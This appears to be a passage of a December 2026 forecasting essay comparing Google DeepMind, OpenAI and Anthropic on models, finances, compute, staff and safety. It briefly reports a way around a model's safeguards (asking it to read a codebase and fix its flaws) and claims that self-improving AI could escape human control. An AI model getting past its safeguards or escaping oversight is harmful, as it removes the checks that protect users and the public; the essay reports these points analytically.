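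Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time after 27 years. He and three other well-known Google figures, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, were founding Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, and John Jumper had already left for rivals.

Six departures are harder to dismiss than two, especially when they include Google's chief scientist and a leader of its main project. If Burja is right that a tradition depends on people who understand why its methods work, losing these people should matter. The success of Gemini 4 is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because Alphabet had started the training run by July, before it announced Dean's departure, so some of those who left had probably shaped the model. A model that the remaining team plans from the start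 will be a better test.

Explanations of why Google fell behind despite its wealth are guesswork. Siegler suggests internal politics, a lack of focus and too much attention to other kinds of AI. Dean told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest, which hints at frustration with working inside one. Google DeepMind also has to share chips with the rest of Google and with cloud customers, and Epoch estimates that it was using slightly less computing power than OpenAI in December 2025. Google might have had trouble turning its resources into a leading model partly because the laboratory received only a share of them.

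Putting Gemini under Kavukcuoglu could help with the lack of focus, and four releases in five weeks is faster than before. But the new structure can't have contributed much to Argon, because the training run was already under way in July.

### Has AI sped up Google's own research?

Google has given two accounts of how much AI is helping it build AI, and they appear to conflict. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. On 29 November, Kavukcuoglu said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

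According to The News International's October report, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, yet around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

Writing code is only part of building a model, which is why a large change in programming can have a small effect overall. Suppose that engineering makes up 40% of the work and AI makes it 1.6 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then goes

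1 / (0.6 + 0.4 / 1.6) ≈ 1.18 times as fast.

The 40% is invented, but the result fits the outside estimate of 15% to 20% for the leading companies. The head of a laboratory might well call that a major factor, while safety assessors who were looking for signs that AI research had started to accelerate out of control might call it insignificant.

The two statements are also partly about different things, since Kavukcuoglu credited AI with both the faster launch schedule and better models. The four Gemini 4 models make different trade-offs between speed and depth, and AI that tunes settings, generates training data and finds bugs could get such variants out sooner without making the best of them much better. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own. The roughly seven weeks between the statements explain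 less of the difference, since the last Gemini 4 models were presumably well advanced when Google published the report.

So both can be true, provided that "major factor" means a useful contribution and not a change in the rate of progress. On the stronger reading they do conflict, because if AI had become the main cause of the laboratory's progress, Google should have found a significant acceleration in October. The October account deserves more weight because it comes with measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave an interview after a difficult year in which Google had every reason to look like a leader. (Google also has reasons to play down acceleration in a safety report, so its own measurements are not above suspicion.)

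### A rival that is also a supplier

Google competes with Anthropic, sells it computing power and owns part of it. Labenz noted in January that Anthropic was buying large numbers of TPUs. Anthropic also rents capacity from Google. Alphabet now sells complete TPU systems to outside customers and called these sales a "meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter. Its stake in Anthropic is large enough to affect its earnings, which were $2.12 a share but would have been $2.67 without paper losses on its holdings in Anthropic and SpaceX, according to the Korean news report *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* (정, 2026). Alphabet is also a founding investor in Dean's new company and will supply it with cloud computing.

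Alphabet's shareholders would therefore gain something if Anthropic came first, which slightly weakens Alphabet's incentive to beat it. Google DeepMind also cannot use the chips that Google sells or rents to Anthropic. Alphabet evidently thinks this is a good trade because the revenue helps pay for more chips, but in a shortage it would have to choose between Google DeepMind and a customer that is ahead of it. Google could in principle hold Anthropic back by refusing to supply more chips, but it would lose revenue and its stake in Anthropic would be worth less. Anthropic also has other suppliers, including SpaceX, so the threat is limited.

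Google DeepMind and Anthropic are still separate players. They have different researchers, train different models and decide separately what to try next, so one can succeed where the other fails. But their chances of success are not fully independent, because a fault in a new generation of TPUs or a long delay in Google's data centres would slow both companies. A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same chips twice, once as Google's wealth and again as Anthropic's capacity.

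### Verdict, 5 December 2026

Google DeepMind is a live player, but if transformative AI arrives within about two years, Google is less likely than either OpenAI or Anthropic to build it first. Gemini 4 returned Google to the front only briefly, and Alphabet's money does little to close a gap of a few months. Over five years or more, Google's chances look at least as good as theirs, because it can fund more failed attempts and is exploring more alternatives to present methods. Its short-term chances would look better if the next Gemini model kept its lead for more than a month or two, and worse if more of the people who know how to build such models left.

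## OpenAI

OpenAI has research as strong as any rival's but depends on outsiders to pay for it. In the third quarter of 2026 its losses exceeded its revenue, and in early December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion fundraising round. Unlike Google DeepMind, it has no parent company to keep funding it if a model fails.

In 2023 OpenAI was the clear leader. It had launched ChatGPT the previous November, and for most of the year no rival had a public model as good as GPT-4. It still looked unstoppable in autumn 2025, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, but then Google's Gemini models outperformed its own. By spring 2026 Anthropic had passed it in sales to businesses, and OpenAI had missed its internal targets for revenue and users. GPT-5.5, released in April, put OpenAI back near the top of the main tests, though by then it was one of several leaders.

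### Models, users and chips

In November 2026 OpenAI's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of Epoch's index. Astra also became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that people can solve but on which leading models had scored under 1% in March. It did so with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup Astra scored 70.3%, according to the test's makers (quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026), while Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The standard setup allows a fairer comparison between the two models, but the adapted one may better show what OpenAI's own researchers can achieve with Astra, since they are free to use it.

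OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), but they bring in less money than one would expect from so many people. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), in August the company expected only about $1 billion a year from advertising, and in November its president, Greg Brockman, said that business customers now provide more than half of its revenue.

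OpenAI probably had more computing power than any other developer at the end of 2025. Yet in September it still felt "very short" of it, according to an unnamed source in a *New York Times* report relayed by 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*. Broadcom plans to install 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's first custom chip in its 2027 financial year. In November the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply another 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). The largest project, a site in Ohio where OpenAI has secured up to 8 gigawatts, will come too late for a short race. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) gives 2028 as the expected date for the first 800 megawatts.

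### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The problem asks whether the equations that describe fluid flow allow a smooth flow to develop infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents (copies of a model that work without step-by-step direction) proved in 88 hours that they do if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). A computer checked the proof.

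That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work, but it may not have taken much of OpenAI's computing power. If each agent kept one H100-equivalent chip busy throughout, the job would have used about 0.6% of the chips that Epoch estimates OpenAI had the previous December, and would have cost $2.6 million at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. With ten chips per agent, it would have used 6% of the chips and cost $26 million. These estimates exclude training the model and any failed attempts, but they suggest that several rivals had enough chips to try the same thing. The result is therefore better evidence of good models and good organisation than of a large number of chips.

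Running thousands of agents at once works best when one success is enough and a computer can recognise it. If each agent has one chance in 10,000 of finding a crucial step, then 10,000 independent agents have about a 63% chance that at least one finds it, and a proof checker can identify the successful attempt. Most scientific and office work has no such checker. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than a 1% chance of completing a 500-step project without error, and extra agents don't help much unless someone can tell which of them succeeded. Astra fell short on Epoch's office tasks. Solving a famous problem in four days therefore doesn't show that AI capable of most skilled work is close.

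The origin of the idea is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a human plan very quickly. That is useful, but it is weaker evidence that they can devise new methods. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

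OpenAI's other striking result of the autumn, a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is easier to compare with a rival's. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic problem in which a computer looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. It stated that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of values. On 26 October OpenAI released an AI refutation with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

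OpenAI's release came ten days after that, so the order of publication doesn't show that OpenAI made the discovery first. The close timing matters more for judging the race. When two companies' unreleased models overturn the same long-standing hypothesis within weeks of each other, neither company is likely to be far ahead in this kind of research.

### Revenue, losses and promises

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The $10.9 billion excludes $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*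 (2026). Including that pay brings the loss to $13.5 billion. This is about 24 times Anthropic's operating loss, so it is probably the figure Pejic used in the comparison.

On the adjusted figures, OpenAI's costs rose from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion in three months. Each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 of extra cost. The loss per dollar of revenue still fell, from about $1.50 to $1.09, because revenue grew twice as fast as costs in percentage terms. If both growth rates held, revenue would overtake costs in about a year, but OpenAI doesn't expect them to hold.

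In a July presentation for a computing deal, OpenAI forecast that it would use $278 billion more cash than its operations generate between 2026 and 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In May it had expected $305 billion. The presentation also forecast revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. The 2026 figure looks attainable. OpenAI took in about $22.4 billion in the first three quarters, so it needs $13.6 billion in the fourth, and it would take in $12.5 billion if monthly revenue stayed at September's level. Reaching $350 billion would then require growth of about 77% a year for four years, which is slower than its present growth but from a much larger base.

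Estimates of what OpenAI will spend on compute differ by more than $250 billion, largely because they count different things. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from the investors' site AIStockWire, adds up signed contracts at face value. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports the research firm Bernstein's estimate of how much of the disclosed contracts will fall due by 2030.

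| Estimate | Date (2026) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | February | OpenAI's public target for compute by 2030 |
| $856 billion | July | OpenAI's private forecast for compute and infrastructure, 2026–2030 |
| $750 billion | September | OpenAI's forecast for compute by 2030, from press reports |
| $614 billion | November | Bernstein's estimate for disclosed contracts by 2030, if all run on schedule |
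| $730 billion | November | AIStockWire's total of signed contracts, including optional amounts |

OpenAI does not owe any of these sums today. Suppliers deliver capacity in stages, and Bernstein expects the bills to follow as data centres open, peaking at $184 billion in 2031. Partners are also financing much of the construction, which allowed OpenAI to raise its spending plans while lowering its forecast of the cash it needs. If money ran short, delays and cancellations could reduce the total, but they would leave OpenAI with fewer chips than planned.

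### The down-round trap

In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that too few investors wanted to take part, so OpenAI cut the target to as much as $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation and then gave them more time to commit. It had secured about $11 billion by early December, although CNBC reported $15 billion in November. OpenAI has also put off its stock-market listing until 2027.

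A down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the previous one. Pejic thinks OpenAI is caught in a "down-round trap". It needs to raise money on the stock market, but a listing would probably value it far below $1.25 trillion. That would bring in comparatively little cash and damage the story that attracts investors. Anthropic listed in November at $1.5 trillion with higher revenue and much smaller losses, so Pejic asks why anyone would choose OpenAI's shares without a heavy discount.

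The discount might well be large. Anthropic's valuation was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The same multiple would value OpenAI at about $880 billion, 30% below its target, before any deduction for its losses. (The companies count sales through cloud partners differently, which makes OpenAI's revenue look somewhat smaller relative to Anthropic's.) But a company can raise money at a lower price by selling more of itself. At $880 billion, OpenAI would have to sell 2.3% of the company instead of 1.6% to raise $20 billion. Even if it somehow raised the whole $278 billion at once, it would sell about 31% instead of 22%, which would hurt its owners but leave the company able to survive.

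The greater danger is that investors would refuse to invest at any price. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they already complain they can't see enough of the company's finances. In October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, some $20 billion less than it had led investors to expect a month earlier. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether it could pay for future computing contracts unless revenue grew faster, according to Axios. OpenAI forecasts that it will use up an average of $56 billion a year, so a full $20 billion round would last a little over four months. It files no public accounts that would show how much cash it already has.

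Pejic may be too pessimistic. Investors had become warier of AI companies in general, and OpenAI's revenue growth sped up after Friar's warning. Pejic blames OpenAI for putting consumers before businesses, but Brockman says its business sales doubled in the third quarter. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) quotes the *Financial Times* as judging it "too soon" to say that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry. On this evidence, OpenAI has a serious funding problem that investors might still solve by accepting a lower price.

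### Too entangled to fail

Labenz suggested on The Cognitive Revolution that a government would rescue OpenAI. This resembles the case for rescuing large banks. If enough other companies depend on OpenAI's payments, its collapse would hurt them, and they or the government would have a reason to prevent it.

Many companies depend on OpenAI. It accounts for nearly half the value of the signed AI computing contracts that AIStockWire counts. Oracle's contract with OpenAI is worth about $300 billion, while its contracts with all customers came to $638 billion. Oracle announced in November that it had fully funded the OpenAI contract after raising $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Nvidia, which wants to sell chips for the Ohio site, has guaranteed up to $105 billion there.

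Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee covers the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent, according to Dina's *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (2026). If OpenAI stopped paying, the guarantee would protect whoever financed the buildings, and the owner could look for another tenant. In July the two companies had discussed guarantees of $250 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), so Nvidia ended up with much less exposure.

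Suppliers can replace OpenAI most easily while chips are scarce. Nvidia's chief executive estimated that supply met only about 70% of demand, which suggests that other developers would take much of the capacity OpenAI gave up. Bernstein sees limited short-term risk for the large cloud companies and more for smaller specialists that rely on expensive loans. If demand for AI fell, suppliers would depend on OpenAI much more, but they would also have less money to help it.

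The remaining possible rescuer is the government. In November 2025 Friar suggested that it might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure, then withdrew the suggestion, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. Politicians often change their minds in a crisis, but public hostility to AI has grown since then, which would make a rescue harder to defend. The government could also save the industry without saving OpenAI. When the United States rescued General Motors in 2009, the factories kept running, but the old shareholders lost nearly everything. Labenz's argument therefore gives some reason to expect OpenAI's data centres to stay in use, but much less reason to expect OpenAI to be using them.

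### If the money ran out

A bankrupt developer's models, code and research notes would still be valuable, so a buyer would probably appear, but it would matter more whether the researchers came too. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back in charge within days. Almost all of them might have moved to a new owner together. That would be harder now, because OpenAI is much larger and several rivals could bid for its best people separately. A large technology company that tried to buy OpenAI might also face a long review, since American competition authorities were already examining such companies' AI deals in November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

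The best-known staff moves at OpenAI in 2026 included both departures and arrivals. Jerry Tworek, who had helped lead the work on reasoning models, left in January. The same month, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up they had co-founded, and Noam Shazeer later joined from Google. These moves don't suggest an exodus, but they came before the autumn's fundraising trouble. OpenAI now pays its staff $2.6 billion a quarter in shares. A sharp fall in its valuation would reduce the value of those shares just when the company most needed people to stay, and researchers might start leaving well before it ran out of cash.

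Suppose, with invented odds, that OpenAI is racing one equally good rival and has a one-in-five chance of a funding failure. If the failure delays OpenAI by six months under a new owner, its chance of winning in that event falls from 50% to 32% under the earlier model with errors of nine months, and its overall chance falls to about 46%. If the researchers scatter and OpenAI drops out of the race, its overall chance is 40%. Its chances remain substantial either way, and the larger loss might fall on its investors. OpenAI's charter also promises to assist a rival in some circumstances.

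### Verdict, 5 December 2026

OpenAI is a live player and, along with Anthropic, one of the two developers most likely to build transformative AI first if it arrives within about two years. Their models and recent discoveries are too close to rank, but OpenAI's weaker finances put it slightly behind. In a race of five years or more, it would have to raise money many times, and its position would be clearly worse than Google's. The outcome of the current funding round will be an early test of that position. OpenAI's chances would suffer little if it raised the money at a lower valuation, but much more if it lost a group of senior researchers.

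## Anthropic

Anthropic makes the Claude models, and in November 2026 its best model shared the top of Epoch's index with OpenAI's. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, when Google and OpenAI had already spent years on large models. It had no chips or data centres of its own. Elon Musk wrote in September 2025 that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". Ten months later he said he had been "clearly wrong" and called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). The admission was awkward for Musk because he had just released a competing model, but by then he was also receiving a great deal of rent from Anthropic.

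### How a late entrant caught up

When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, they took with them what Burja calls a living tradition. Dario Amodei, in remarks quoted by Contrary Research, describes them as a group who had made GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. He says they believed that models would keep improving almost without limit as developers added compute, but that compute alone would not give a model good values.

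Anthropic rented its computing power. In the first half of 2026 it spent only $482 million on property and equipment, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Investors provided much of the money. The valuations below come from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), and AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). In the revenue column, the May and November figures are the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

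| Date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | Over $5 billion | Under 37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $46 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |

Anthropic's eightfold rise in valuation came more from higher sales than from investor enthusiasm, since investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue in November 2026 than a year earlier. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Businesses usually pay for each use of a model, so Anthropic earned more as they used Claude for more of their work, whereas most people who use a chatbot at home pay nothing.

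Anthropic released its current best model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November. The model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's changes. This was the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Anthropic chose the rivals in that comparison, but the independent tester Artificial Analysis also ranked Fable 5.2 first at its highest setting. Fable 5.2 also beat OpenAI's Astra on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. These leads are narrow, and a maintainer would still reject about half of Fable 5.2's code changes.

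Good figures on staff retention are scarce. In 2025 the venture-capital firm SignalFire put Anthropic's two-year retention at 80%, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. These figures are old, but they are consistent with Labenz's impression in January 2026 and with John Jumper's later move from Google. All seven founders were still involved in October, when Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, named them as joint holders of 50.1% of the shareholder votes. The sale could weaken retention, because many employees will be rich enough to leave once they can sell their shares freely.

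### Revenue and the $895 billion

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. But its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and OpenAI grew just as fast that quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models, their unease about how long Anthropic keeps the data they give Fable, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Price cuts and discounts also cost Anthropic about $600 million.

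Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, following a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company mainly blames compute it had to buy at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts. The loss also includes $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity, without which Anthropic would have made a profit. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because the company's value had risen. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules treat an increase in the value of those shares as a loss.

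The larger risk is that Anthropic has committed to pay suppliers $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers have made no such commitments and can leave at any time.

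The company does have about $226 billion to fall back on. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it offered 956 million new shares at $83 each, or $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The usual figure of $81 billion includes shares that existing holders sold.

As a rough stress test, suppose that Anthropic's revenue stops growing and that the $70 billion is its entire compute bill for the coming year. Epoch's estimate for the third quarter implies that Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on compute, so its costs would rise by $30 billion and its annual operating loss would rise to about $32 billion. The $226 billion would cover seven years of such losses, or a little over three if Anthropic also lost half its revenue. Both figures are too high, because the bills are much larger after the first year.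 Even so, Anthropic could survive a bad year much more easily than OpenAI.

### Renting from competitors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of Anthropic's long-term cloud capacity. They also sell competing AI, own stakes in Anthropic and buy its models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own needs first in a shortage and could learn about its business from the compute it orders (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the minimum that Anthropic owes each of them.

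| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | The same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | The same |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 | Either side can end it on 90 days' notice |
| Partners in "Anthropic Direct" | $125.2 billion in rent over five years | Partners provide and run data centres for Anthropic's use |

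SpaceX is the least secure of these suppliers. It had capacity to rent out because Musk had built more than users of his Grok models needed, an analyst told Axios in *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic pays roughly $1.25 billion a month for access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, according to the Star-Telegram, or nearly $8 per chip-hour. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the bill at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything in its two agreements. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on all its compute in the third quarter averaged only slightly more, about $3.3 billion a month.

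SpaceX can give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March, before most of the replacement capacity is ready. Musk has promised never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly", but the promise isn't part of the contract. It matters because, although SpaceX would lose more than $35 billion a year in rent by cutting Anthropic off, it could probably find another tenant while chips are scarce.

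Anthropic's best protection is having several suppliers. It spent years building software that moves work between Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, so losing one supplier would slow it down but not stop it. The Direct programme should further reduce its reliance on rivals, though Anthropic will still be a tenant.

### Eighteen days without Fable

A government can cut off a leading model faster than any supplier can. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

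The letter gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Another reason, according to the Washington Examiner, was that officials were worried by reports of suspected Chinese hackers using Mythos without permission.

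The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reports that the co-founder Tom Brown had by then met the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, while Amodei deliberately kept his distance from the talks. According to Bove, Anthropic announced that it would let federal officials test its leading models before release and would assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also offered to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is.

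The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it could disrupt research as well as sales. But an eighteen-day interruption makes little difference to who comes first. In the earlier model with errors of nine months, it would lower one of two equal rivals' chance of winning from 50% to about 48%, while a six-month delay would lower it to 32%. DW reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A long restriction on one company could decide who wins, whereas restrictions on every leader would mostly delay the result.

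Anthropic was already on poor terms with the government. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" because it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this order did not follow a transparent process. A leader in this position has to plan for political risk even when its models are no more dangerous than its rivals'.

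### The case for a safety-minded competitor

Anthropic's founders set out to build AI even though they thought it could be extremely dangerous. Their defenders argue that a careful company among the leading developers can study the strongest models, influence laws and industry practices, and perhaps keep a careless rival from building transformative AI first.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, set out a version of this argument in the 2022 essay *Racing through a minefield*. Several developers are crossing a minefield at the same time, and an explosion would hurt everyone. A developer that runs may set off a mine, but one that creeps may leave the way open to somebody more reckless. Karnofsky wants careful developers to stay ahead and use the time to find a safe path, warn others about the mines and deploy AI that defends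 against dangerous systems. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and so has a personal interest in the question.)

The argument about research is fairly good, because some failures appear only in the most capable models. But researchers who need access to a strong model don't have to work for the company that built it. A rival could give them access, or a law could require it to.

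Influence is harder to judge. Anthropic helped write the jailbreak scale because it was a leading developer, and rivals sometimes match or exceed its practices. OpenAI now leads on risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), because it runs a broader set of tests and works with a range of outside testers. Anthropic may have helped set that standard, or OpenAI may have reached it independently. A company can also use its influence to resist rules, as critics say Anthropic has done.

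How much it matters who wins depends on how much the developers' risks differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if an ordinary developer wins and 15% if a careful one does, and that the careful one has a 40% chance of winning. By competing, it lowers the overall risk from 20% to 18%. But if the added competition makes everyone hurry and raises each developer's risk by more than about a ninth, its competing increases the overall risk. If the careful developer's risk is instead 5%, competing lowers the overall risk to 14%, and the haste would have to raise each developer's risk by more than two-fifths to cancel the benefit.

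The safety index suggests a small difference between the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI got a C, but both got a D+ for existential safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. xAI failed. These grades measure policies and disclosures, which may reveal little about how a company would behave in the last months of a race. If the grades are a fair guide, the case for Anthropic is much stronger if it displaces xAI than if it displaces OpenAI.

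### Objections and the November statement

One objection is that another strong competitor speeds up all the others. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway. This suggests that one company's restraint does little when others are ready to go ahead. But Anthropic may have more effect now that it is a leader with $895 billion of commitments. Its promises to pay help other companies finance data centres, which someone else could rent if Anthropic later slowed down.

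Another objection, raised by Labenz, is that "better us than them" can justify any step. If a rival's victory would be worse, the same reasoning supports building faster, accepting more risk and loosening an inconvenient promise. A critical post discussed in *What could be more topical on the EAF* alleges that fundraising and competition already influence Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety rules do. Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon everything it wanted counts against the strongest form of this charge, because the refusal hurt the company. But that dispute was about how a customer could use Claude, and Anthropic did not have to slow its research.

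Jacob Coxon, who spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. According to PBS (2026), Coxon said the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. He also said he didn't think Anthropic was currently cutting corners, but he expected competition to push even a careful company to take greater risks.

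The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to its signatories, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has weakened its pledges. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a "rare coalition". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories include Steven Pinker, Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, along with Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. A few, such as the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, run or have run companies that compete with Anthropic.

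The charges have some basis. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center cites Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, and accuses it of lobbying to weaken safety bills. But the statement's introduction concedes that Anthropic's rivals are also racing towards self-improving AI, and singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as the safe one, which is a charge of hypocrisy. The signatories don't address whether Anthropic, even if unsafe, is safer than whoever would take its place. They also don't say what it should do instead, which would have been difficult because some of them want to stop AI and others want to speed it up. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, comes closer to Labenz's worry when he warns of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

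Anthropic's prospectus, filed three weeks earlier, is more relevant to Karnofsky's argument. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company, but it will slow development only if the whole industry does. This may be sensible, since a leader that stops alone might be overtaken. But Karnofsky valued a lead because a careful developer could use it to take precautions, and a company that won't slow down alone gives up much of that benefit.

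Shareholders couldn't easily stop Anthropic from changing its mind. The founders control just over half of the ordinary votes, and a trust with no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the board, although Mowshowitz notes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's obligations to suppliers would be harder to escape, because it owes them money whether or not it decides that its next model is safe to sell.

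### Evidence that could settle the argument

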